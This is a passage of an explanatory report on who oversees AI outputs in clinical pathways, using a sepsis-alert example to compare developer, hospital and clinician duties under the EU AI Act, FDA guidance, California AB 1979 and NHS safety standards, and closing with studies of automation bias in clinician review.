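# Who oversees AI in clinical pathways: dividing responsibility among clinicians, supervisors and developers

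## Clinical pathways, AI outputs and the people who oversee them

A clinical pathway is a written plan that sets the order, timing and responsible staff for the care of a defined group of patients, such as people with a suspected stroke or people about to have a hip replaced. Hospitals have used such plans widely since the 1980s. More recently they have begun to add AI outputs to them, including risk scores, image readings, draft diagnoses and prescription renewals. These outputs usually require someone to check them and someone with the authority to overrule them, often the same person, as well as someone who would notice if the whole system started to get worse. Much of the argument over clinical AI is about who those people should be and whether they can do the job.

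### Pathways and protocols

A clinical pathway differs from a guideline mainly in being local. *Clinical pathways as a quality strategy* (European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, 2019) gives the example of a guideline that recommends outpatient rehabilitation, to which the pathway adds when the referral is sent and who receives it. Terminology varies widely. The same paper cites a count of 84 terms that can refer to a clinical pathway, including "protocol", and in Bulgaria "clinical pathway" is the name for a unit of hospital payment. A workable distinction is that the pathway is the plan for the whole course of care, while the protocol is the document with the instructions staff follow at each step.

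Clinical pathways involved dividing up work long before AI. The definition in the European Pathways Association's *About care pathways* includes coordinating the care team's roles, sequencing its activities and recording where care departed from the plan. The Observatory cites a review of 27 studies with 11,398 participants, which found shorter stays, lower costs and fewer in-hospital complications with pathways, but no effect on readmissions or in-hospital deaths.

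An adult who arrives in an emergency department with a fever and a racing pulse may have sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guideline panel (2026) recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients with a score such as NEWS, which adds up points for vital signs. The panel suggests following a positive screen with a "code sepsis" huddle, in which staff from several professions meet at the bedside. They take blood cultures, ideally before giving any antimicrobial drug, and measure lactate, which tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen.

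Staff then judge how likely sepsis is and whether the patient is in shock. If the patient may be in septic shock, or if sepsis is probable even without shock, the drugs should start at once, ideally within an hour of recognition. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, staff investigate quickly and give the drugs within three hours of first suspicion if the concern persists. If infection looks unlikely and there is no shock, they hold off on the drugs and keep monitoring the patient. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence behind these time limits as very low, so a hospital that copies them into its protocol turns weakly supported advice into a rule for its staff. The hospital also has to add local details that an international panel cannot know, such as which nurse calculates the score on a night shift and whom that nurse calls.

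### What an AI output does

An AI output is anything an AI system passes into the pathway, and almost every step in the sepsis example could include one. A model can estimate the risk of sepsis from the patient's record at triage. Others can summarize that record for the huddle, suggest an antibiotic, or predict who will need an intensive care bed. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that developers and hospitals must tie a model's output to a defined user, a clinical decision and a downstream action before it can help in practice. That suggests sorting outputs by how much they leave for a person to do.

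| The output... | Example in the sepsis pathway | What is left for staff |
|---|---|---|
| informs | A risk score in the patient's record | Notice it and decide whether it matters |
| ranks | A waiting list in order of estimated risk | See the patients, including those at the bottom |
| recommends | A prompt to start a particular antibiotic | Accept, change or reject it |
| drafts | An order or note that waits for a signature | Correct it and sign |
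| acts | A lactate test that the system orders itself | Find out, and reverse it if wrong |

The same model can belong in any of these rows. It informs when it displays a risk score on a screen, ranks when the hospital's software uses that score to reorder the waiting list, and acts when a score above 0.8 triggers a blood test. Its accuracy in a published study would be identical for all three uses, but they differ in how much human judgement comes between the score and the patient.

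Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, point out that AI triage of referrals can change who gets access to care without diagnosing anybody. They count the people it pushes down the queue among those it affects. This effect is easy to underrate because there may be no single moment at which anyone approves or rejects anything, and a doctor who works carefully from the top of the list won't see what happens to the patients still waiting.

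### Reviewing, supervising and monitoring

People use "oversight" for three activities that need different staff and information. Reviewing an output means looking at one score, alert or draft for one patient and deciding what to do with it. Supervising means being responsible for how someone else handles cases, as a senior doctor is for a trainee. Clinicians can now also supervise AI systems that interview patients. System monitoring means measuring how an AI system performs across many patients once it is in use.

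Suppose 100 patients with sepsis pass through a department in a month and the system raises an alert for 60 of them. The doctors who answer alerts see those 60 patients, plus the false alarms. Even if they review every alert correctly, they won't learn about the other 40, because a missed case produces no alert. Somebody has to compare the alerts with patients' final diagnoses to find those cases. However, a monthly report on missed cases doesn't help a patient who is about to receive an unnecessary antibiotic because of a false alarm.

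Supervision is the hardest of these to apply to AI because it rests on a professional relationship. A trainee has a licence and duties of her own, and can say when a task is beyond her competence. For this reason, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) use the term "task allocation" rather than "delegation" in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*. On their account, an AI system may complete a sequence of technical actions but has no authority to determine care, and people remain accountable and legally responsible for the tasks they give it. So a clinician who supervises an AI system must answer for its work without a junior colleague who shares that responsibility.

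### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual terms for human oversight of AI come from engineering. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), sets out three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in if needed. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts without human review.

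These labels describe where a human stands relative to an action but don't specify which human, and in a hospital that is most of the problem. A sepsis alert that needs a response puts somebody in the loop, but that could be the triage nurse, the junior doctor, the consultant, or a nurse watching screens in another building. The label also doesn't specify whether that person may dismiss the alert alone or what happens if nobody answers.

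Some arrangements don't fit the labels. Suppose software orders antibiotics and sends the order to the pharmacy unless a doctor cancels it within ten minutes. This works much like review before action on a quiet afternoon, when a doctor is at the screen. But at three in the morning, when the only doctor is in the resuscitation room and thirty other patients are waiting, the software is in effect acting alone, even though the hospital's paperwork would describe both situations with the same phrase.

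AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* describe human-in-the-loop as "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and replace the single loop with four. The design loop brings clinicians and patients into building the tool. The governance loop covers which tool goes where, who approves it and on what evidence. The clinical loop is the bedside encounter, and the learning loop covers monitoring and updates after deployment. This is an improvement because it separates the doctor's response to an alert from the hospital's decision to buy the system. However, the definitions of the last three loops consist largely of questions that begin with "who", which a hospital that adopts them must still answer.

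The imprecision matters because the label affects how strictly people treat a system. AMIA wants the heaviest regulatory scrutiny for systems that act directly on patient data, and notes that tools mediated by a clinician generally count as lower risk. That is reasonable if the clinician does review the output. But El Arab and colleagues observe that having a professional at the end of a workflow does not show that the review was informed, timely or independent, or that anyone could have interrupted the process. If the review is nominal, the system gets lighter scrutiny because of a safeguard that isn't working.

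### The parties

Nearly every arrangement involves the same four parties. The developer is the company or team that builds and updates the AI system. The deploying organisation is the hospital, clinic or health system that uses it. EU law calls the developer the provider and the deploying organisation the deployer, and gives each different duties. The reviewing clinician is the treating clinician who sees an output and decides whether to act on it. The supervising clinician is accountable for case-level work done by another person or an AI system.

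*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* sets out a fairly standard division of labour. Developers define the intended use, document the limitations and validate updates. Healthcare organisations handle procurement, local evaluation, training, monitoring and incident response. Clinicians interpret the output in light of the individual patient. The work is split this way because a clinician cannot inspect the training data, change an update, or tell from her own patients that the system's performance is drifting.

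In practice, the developer and the deploying organisation can be the same body, since emergency departments often use risk scores built locally and outside regulation (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician in the loop*). The deploying organisation's work is also divided among several roles. In *Roles and responsibilities*, Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet) lists operations and IT staff who keep the system running, clinical experts who train colleagues and report deviations, privacy and legal specialists, and a system owner with overall responsibility. The directorate notes that the Vestre Viken hospital trust has designated "AI radiologists" with particular expertise in the system their colleagues use.

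Whatever these parties leave undone tends to fall to the clinician treating the patient. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, an analysis of how to govern such tools, divides the checks among a central regulator, the hospital and the individual provider, with a large share going to the provider. Research shows that providers are poorly prepared for this work.

Some choices about a system's purpose, threshold, population or priorities may have nobody who clearly takes responsibility for justifying them. Liu and Liu call these "unclaimed decisions". The alert threshold in the sepsis example could easily become one. A low threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alarms. If the developer ships a default and the hospital's IT department doesn't change it, the doctors on shift deal with the consequences of a trade-off that nobody involved would say they had made.

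### What a role specification contains

The proposed remedy is a role specification, the part of a protocol that sets out who must do what with an AI output. It has five parts: the person, the task, the time limit, the authority and the record. Liu and Liu similarly ask institutions to define who reviews, when, with what information, scope for judgement and power to override, and with what documentation. Their proposal is normative, and nobody has yet tested it. *From model failure to system harm* also recommends explicit responsibilities for verification, override, escalation and documentation, because studies of alerts and their implementation show that repeated notifications and shifted checking work change how people respond.

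Here is how the five parts might look for a sepsis alert. The entries are invented and come from no real hospital.

| Part | Invented entry for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Person | The emergency doctor assigned to the patient; if there is none, the senior doctor on shift |
| Task | Examine the patient, read the vital signs and recent results, and judge sepsis probable, possible or unlikely |
| Time limit | 15 minutes from the alert; after that the alert passes to the senior doctor, who has 10 more |
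| Authority | The doctor may reject the alert alone and may order tests and drugs. The nurse may take cultures and lactate but may not dismiss the alert. The senior doctor may switch the department back to manual screening if the system misbehaves |
| Record | The judgement, the time and a one-line reason, stored with the score and the software version |

The sentence "a clinician reviews all sepsis alerts" would satisfy most descriptions of a human in the loop, but it omits the longer version's override (the doctor may reject the output), escalation rule (an unanswered alert moves to somebody more senior) and stop authority (a named person may switch the system off). The extra detail also makes gaps easier to see. For instance, the guideline's one-hour limit runs from recognition of sepsis, but the table doesn't specify whether an alert counts as recognition. If it does, a doctor who takes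 her full 15 minutes to respond has 45 left. If the clock starts only when she agrees with the alert, a slow response won't count against the hour in the hospital's statistics.

Even a complete table can describe a job that nobody can do. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. She has full authority to override the tool, but doing so means extra documentation, a conversation to reassure the patient, and exposure to a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right. Accepting the flag may lead to care that the patient doesn't need. The burdens of overriding, together with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny, may leave her authority with little practical effect.

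*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which used newborn discharge as its test context, found that responsibility, authority and the ability to verify can belong to different people. Staff who recognised a problem, and even escalated it, did not necessarily gain control over the final decision. The nurse in the invented table is in that position if she can see that an alert is false but has to wait for a doctor to dismiss it.

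A commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which Duke Health summarises in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, lists four conditions for human judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. The last two differ because a doctor may have permission to stop an order but no button to do it. How often hospitals meet these conditions has to be measured, and in some areas there is very little evidence. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 28 reports on AI in nursing and found none that evaluated what happens to accountability, or to redress for the patient, after an AI-related error. Any protocol therefore needs to be checked to see whether the person it names has the knowledge, time and power that its writers assumed.

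## Duties of developers, hospitals and clinicians

When a hospital writes a role specification for a sepsis alert, lawmakers, regulators and accreditation bodies have already assigned parts of the work, mostly to the developer and the hospital. These rules give the treating clinician few duties of her own, even though several of the rules depend on her judgement to make the system safe.

### The EU AI Act

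The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight and splits them between two articles. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Developers can build safeguards into the product, such as a screen that shows which readings raised a score. They can also identify safeguards that the hospital must put in place, such as a second reader for certain scans.

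Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or override them, and stop the system with a button or similar control. The developer must make all this possible. It can't ensure that a tired doctor will question a recommendation, but it can avoid a design in which accepting one takes one click and rejecting it takes six.

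Article 26 sets out the duties of the deploying organisation. A hospital must use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor how the system operates and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities, which is the closest the Act comes to giving hospitals the authority to stop a system.

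Neither article gives clinicians duties as clinicians. A clinician appears only as the person the hospital has assigned to oversight, unless she runs her own practice and so is also the deploying organisation. The Act doesn't specify whether the overseer should be the treating doctor, a nurse or a specialist in another building, and Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff. That seems right for a law that also covers recruitment software and border control, but it leaves most of a role specification undecided. Requiring the overseer to have "authority" does rule out some bad arrangements. For example, a hospital could hardly assign oversight to the nurse in the invented sepsis protocol, who isn't allowed to dismiss an alert.

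### Medical devices and the postponed dates

Most clinical AI in the EU also falls under the older Medical Device Regulation, which covers software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The regulation places almost all its duties on the manufacturer, who must manage risks, gather clinical evidence, write the instructions and monitor the product's performance after sale. The manufacturer must also consider the training and working conditions of the people who will use the device. The regulation has no equivalent of Article 26 of the AI Act, so a hospital that buys a certified product has no general duty under it to name an overseer, although national law may add duties.

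The two laws overlap on purpose. An AI medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act if an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to examine it before sale, as is required for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed an amendment, described in IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, that would have loosened this link by moving device law to a different section of the Act's first annex, where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The final compromise left the amendment out, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, so developers of AI devices will have to meet both sets of rules.

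The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported as in force by late July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, and from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's third annex. The postponed rules are Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and these include Articles 14 and 26. So for most AI medical devices, the Act won't require a hospital to assign an overseer until August 2028.

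Emergency departments may have less time than that. The third annex includes systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare, and IPN observed at the proposal stage that the annex might cover some medical devices. It isn't clear which date applies to a triage tool that is also a medical device, so a hospital that uses one would be prudent to plan for December 2027.

### The FDA and the reviewable recommendation

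In the United States, the first federal question is whether software is a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026 to replace one from three weeks earlier.

Software is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information of the kind clinicians normally discuss. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

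According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends meeting the last of these by having the software or its labelling identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A summary in the National Law Review adds that outputs should include patient-specific context. For a sepsis score, that would mean showing the doctor that the score rose because of falling blood pressure and high lactate, and telling her if the developer had validated it only on adults.

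The January revision changed how the FDA treats time pressure. The agency used to treat it as a reason why software might fail the third criterion, but now considers it mainly under the fourth, because a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is time-critical. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to another analysis in the National Law Review. Time pressure fits better under the fourth criterion, since an explanation is little help to clinicians who have no time to read it. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A sepsis alert with a one-hour treatment target would seem to qualify, but a warning that a patient on a ward may deteriorate within two days is much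 harder to classify.

To stay outside device regulation, software previously had to offer a list of options. The FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The change is defensible, since adding bad options would be pointless, but it leaves the clinician with less to compare, which puts more weight on her ability to review the reasoning.

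The guidance covers whether the developer makes review possible, but it gives no one at the hospital a duty to carry out that review. A developer can avoid FDA oversight because a doctor could check each recommendation, and the hospital can then use the software in a clinic where doctors have thirty seconds per patient. Whether clinicians catch errors even with enough time is a separate empirical question.

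The hospital's side of the arrangement comes largely from accreditation. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. It has seven elements:

- policies and governance structures
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security and data use protections
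- ongoing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

The Joint Commission followed it with a certification in 2026. These elements address much of what Article 26 covers in Europe, and go further on learning from incidents across hospitals. But adoption is voluntary, and the hospitals most likely to adopt them presumably already have a governance committee.

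### California's AB 1979

California has gone further and imposed a legal duty on hospitals. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). The bill, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), has two main provisions on clinical AI.

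Under the first, health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever an AI decision-support system informs a patient's care. The definition includes any AI system whose prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so a simple risk score counts.

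Second, these organisations may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The law does not cover reminders, record-update messages and similar communications, as long as they involve no professional judgement.

Earlier drafts were much stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the March version prohibited AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement. Read literally, this would have ruled out nearly every AI output in the sepsis pathway. By late April, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the bill instead required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI output, and that a professional exercised independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision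 based on one.

In May, Farouk's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), written on behalf of the California Hospital Association, urged Assembly members to vote no unless the bill was amended, arguing that AI tools help clinicians by detecting problems earlier and reducing burnout. The bill had the softer wording by 2 July. The Medical Board of California took a neutral position on that version, while the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that board's support.

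The April text required a professional to exercise judgement, whereas the enacted text requires that she retain the ability to do so. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a hospital can't prove what a doctor was thinking when she clicked "accept", but it does control her caseload, her permissions and whether her manager penalises her for disagreeing with the software. A duty about ability therefore covers things the hospital can fix. But a doctor who approves 200 outputs an hour without reading them also retains the ability to disagree, at least formally. The statute doesn't mention time, so the duty's effect will depend largely on whether boards and courts treat having enough time as part of ability.

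Enforcement also looks weak. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians, and licensing boards may seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The section sets no specific fine for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps, though it leaves other legal remedies open.

Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575. Under the bill, each health worker using an employer's decision-support system would have received a written notice about it, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. Workers could also have complained to the Labor Commissioner if an employer retaliated against them for overriding an output or relying on it, according to a California Legislature analysis. Without that protection, "independent judgment" depends rather heavily on the employer's goodwill. Newsom did sign SB 503, which requires both developers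 and deploying organisations to mitigate bias and keep documentation, as Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports.

### England's paired safety standards

The NHS in England has divided clinical risk management between developer and hospital since 2009, before most current AI products existed. The DCB0129 standard applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that a manufacturer must run a proportionate risk management process, maintain safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The hospital must do equivalent work and appoint its own officer.

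A clinical safety officer is a registered clinician with training in risk management who reviews and approves the safety case for a system. The officer's main document is the hazard log, a running list of the ways the system could harm a patient, with the causes, the controls and the remaining risk. For a sepsis alert, the hazard might be "no alert for a patient with sepsis", the cause might be a threshold too high for local patients, and the control might be that nurses continue to calculate the NEWS score by hand.

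The manufacturer and the hospital keep separate logs because each can see hazards the other can't. The manufacturer knows that its model performs poorly when a lactate result is missing, but only the hospital knows that its laboratory is slow at weekends or that night alerts go to a pager nobody carries. NHS guidance also warns developers that meeting ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, doesn't replace meeting DCB0129, because the NHS standard has obligations that ISO 14971 doesn't fully cover (AI and Digital Regulations Service).

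Sources differ on how binding the standards are. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's guidance for developers, describes compliance as legally required. NHS England says only that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. That is a weaker duty than having to comply. Parliament has since created stronger powers. A duty to comply with information standards came into force in July 2025, and since February 2026 the law has also allowed such a duty to apply to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers.

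NHS England is revising its digital clinical safety standards. In 11 focus groups that it held between January and July 2025, every group supported keeping the requirements mandatory and identified gaps, including AI governance. Participants also considered the existing compliance mechanisms insufficient. A public consultation then ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Until new versions appear, hospitals are applying standards from 2018 to products that nobody could have anticipated at the time.

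The UK government has started to redesign the wider system. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published 44 proposals in September 2026 in *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* highlights several that affect how responsibilities are divided. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should state who delivers which risk controls (recommendation 28), health departments should define what readiness for AI means (30), and providers should make sure their staff can use the tools (33).

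HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants clearer contracts, partly so that frontline staff don't bear all the responsibility once a product is in use. Many AI products reach the market as Class I devices, the lowest risk class, on the manufacturer's own declaration, and the Commission also thinks some of them may need more oversight.

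HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from England's health safety investigation body, endorsed the shared approach, arguing that no single organisation can manage the safety of AI. This is true, but when responsibility is shared, each party can easily believe that another is doing the work. The recommendation on contracts is probably the most useful of the set because a contract has to name who is responsible. It will help less where a small hospital signs a large supplier's standard terms.

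The government confirmed on 6 October 2026 that it would take forward all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). No law has changed yet. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA has promised a detailed roadmap by spring 2027 and plans a working group on who is responsible for what.

### The duties side by side

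| Rule | Developer | Deploying organisation | Treating clinician | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Design for effective oversight | Assign competent people with authority; monitor; keep logs; suspend use if there is a risk | Only what the hospital assigns to her | Applies to AI medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manage risk, show safety and performance, follow up after sale | Few direct duties; national law may add more | No oversight duty | In force |
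| FDA decision-support guidance | Make the basis of a recommendation reviewable, or meet device rules | None | None, though the exclusion assumes she can review | Current; guidance, so not binding |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Not the main audience | Seven elements, from governance to training | Takes part in training and reporting | Voluntary |
| California AB 1979 | None | Reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement; no AI acting alone in licensed functions | No separate duty to review each output | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
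| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | Hazard log, safety case, clinical safety officer | The same for its own use of the system | None, unless she is the safety officer | Health bodies must have regard to them; revision pending |

The clinician's column is nearly empty because her obligations come from her licence and the ordinary standard of care, which still apply when software suggests an antibiotic. Liability law determines what happens to her if she follows bad advice. In practice, the rules leave her with a broad professional duty but few specific entitlements, such as a right to know how the system works or how it has changed.

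### A threshold changes overnight

Suppose hospitals complain about false alarms from a sepsis model, and the developer responds by raising the alert threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 for all its customers. The model still produces the same scores.

These are invented figures for one hospital over a month:

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who trigger an alert | 60 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
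| False alarms | 240 | 150 |
| Total alerts | 300 | 202 |

If each alert takes a doctor 15 minutes, the change frees about 24 hours of her department's time. It also means eight more patients with sepsis arrive without setting off an alert. This might be a good trade for a hospital where nurses screen everyone by hand and doctors have begun to ignore the alerts, but it could be a terrible one for a hospital that has let manual screening lapse. The developer can't tell from outside which kind it is dealing with.

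The doctors on the morning shift most need to know about the change, but they are badly placed to discover it themselves because all they notice is a quieter department. Nurses who have learned to find an absence of alerts mildly reassuring should now find it less so. Whoever tracks the system's performance also needs the date of the change, or they may spend weeks trying to work out why alerts fell by a third.

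The legal duties to tell these people are patchy. Under the AI Act, a developer's instructions must describe any changes it planned at the time of the original assessment, which helps the hospital but doesn't guarantee that ward staff will be told. In California, one could argue that notice is a reasonable step because a doctor can't judge independently without knowing what the absence of an alert means, but AB 1979 doesn't mention updates.

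Re-testing starts with the developer, who must decide whether the change is large enough to involve a regulator. In the United States, the maker of a cleared device generally needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The AI Act has a similar test for a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The Act generally covers systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, so an update can bring an older product under the Act.

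Developers can avoid repeated submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which lets regulators authorise certain changes in advance (Mills & Reeve, *AI In Healthcare*, 2026). In the FDA's version, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and the likely effect on benefits and risks. A plan for the sepsis model might let the threshold move between 0.55 and 0.70 as long as the model still catches at least half of all cases in a test set. The UK has no settled rules for these plans yet. According to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), participants in the agency's regulatory sandbox asked for clear guidance on them, and the agency promised a draft by December 2026.

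These plans are sensible because without them a developer might leave a known problem unfixed for a year to avoid paperwork. But the agreement is between the developer and the regulator. The move to 0.70 would fall within the plan, so it could be lawful, but it would catch 52% of cases and could leave the hospital worse off.

For that reason the hospital should re-test too. DCB0160 comes closest to requiring this, because it covers the deployment of a "new or modified" system, according to the NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements*. The hospital's clinical safety officer would have to reopen the hazard log, find the entry on missed sepsis and decide whether the controls are still good enough. Testing a threshold change takes little work. An analyst can take the stored scores from the last three months, apply both thresholds and count the difference. If the developer had retrained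 the model, the old scores would be useless, and the hospital would need to run the new version silently beside the old one for a while.

The standards suit software that a supplier delivers in new versions and the hospital installs when ready, but NHS England's review acknowledges that developers now release small changes continuously. If the software runs on the developer's servers, a change made on Saturday night may affect patients before the safety officer opens the hazard log on Monday to assess it.

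Hospitals are in their weakest position when they want to refuse a change. None of the rules in the table gives a hospital an express right to keep the old threshold. It can approve or reject a modified system under DCB0160, and under Article 26 it will have to suspend a system that it has reason to think presents a risk. If the software is hosted remotely, rejecting or suspending it may mean switching off the whole tool, and a hospital that objected to losing eight correct alerts a month would then lose 52.

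If hospitals could veto any update, a developer with 200 customers could end up maintaining dozens of versions, and some hospitals would keep running one with a known fault. A better rule would distinguish repairs from changes in priorities. If the developer fixes a bug that makes the model misread potassium results, it should install the fix at once and tell everyone. But a new threshold changes a trade-off whose consequences the hospital has to deal with, so the hospital should have to agree first.

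For now, that rule has to go into the contract, in line with the National Commission's recommendation 28. The contract could set a notice period for threshold changes, guarantee that the hospital can return to the previous setting, and name the person at the hospital who accepts each change. It could also let the hospital choose its own threshold within a range that the developer has tested. Staying within that range matters in the EU because a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the developer's legal duties.

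None of these arrangements gives an individual doctor a say over the update. She can examine patients who haven't triggered an alert and report her concerns. The senior doctor in the hypothetical protocol described earlier could also return the department to manual screening until the safety officer has reviewed the numbers. To do that during a night shift, she would need the developer's message to reach the staff on duty as well as the IT department.

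## Clinician review of each output before action

California's AB 1979 requires hospitals to preserve a clinician's ability to exercise independent judgement. A protocol can go further and require a clinician to independently judge every output before anyone acts on it. According to BMJ (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use.

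Sign-off is a recorded approval that an AI output must have before it takes effect. If software drafts an antibiotic order, for example, the pharmacy doesn't receive it until a doctor signs it. Viewing an output is a much weaker check. Hospital records may show that a doctor opened a chart containing a sepsis score, but she may not have agreed with the score or even noticed it. A practical test for sign-off is whether an order stays on hold when nobody responds. If it goes through unless someone cancels it, it doesn't need anyone's approval.

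Sign-off works best for drafts and recommendations because the clinician can withhold them, whereas a risk score influences the doctor as soon as they read it.

Written out in full, the argument for sign-off goes roughly like this:

1. The reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones.
2. She has the time and information she needs to do so.
3. She is free to disagree with the system.
4. Her mistakes are independent of the system's, so she is likely to catch the ones it makes.
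5. Therefore, reviewed outputs are safer than unreviewed ones.

The conclusion compares a reviewed output with the same output used without review, whereas many trials compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. Doctors with AI could outperform doctors without it even if their review makes the AI's outputs worse, so the two comparisons need to be assessed separately.

### Spotting a wrong output

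*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the errors caused by automation bias into commission and omission. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, she fails to act because the system didn't prompt her. Sign-off can help only with commission errors, because in an omission error there is no alert to review.

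*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

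Experience helped, but even the senior radiologists judged fewer than half the cases correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the system and made nearly a third of the later suggestions wrong, so a hospital shouldn't expect these exact figures from a real product.

Training seems an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, recruited physicians who had already completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received the advice unmodified, while the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both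 groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given unmodified advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Those with unmodified advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the groups did about equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was roughly twice as large.

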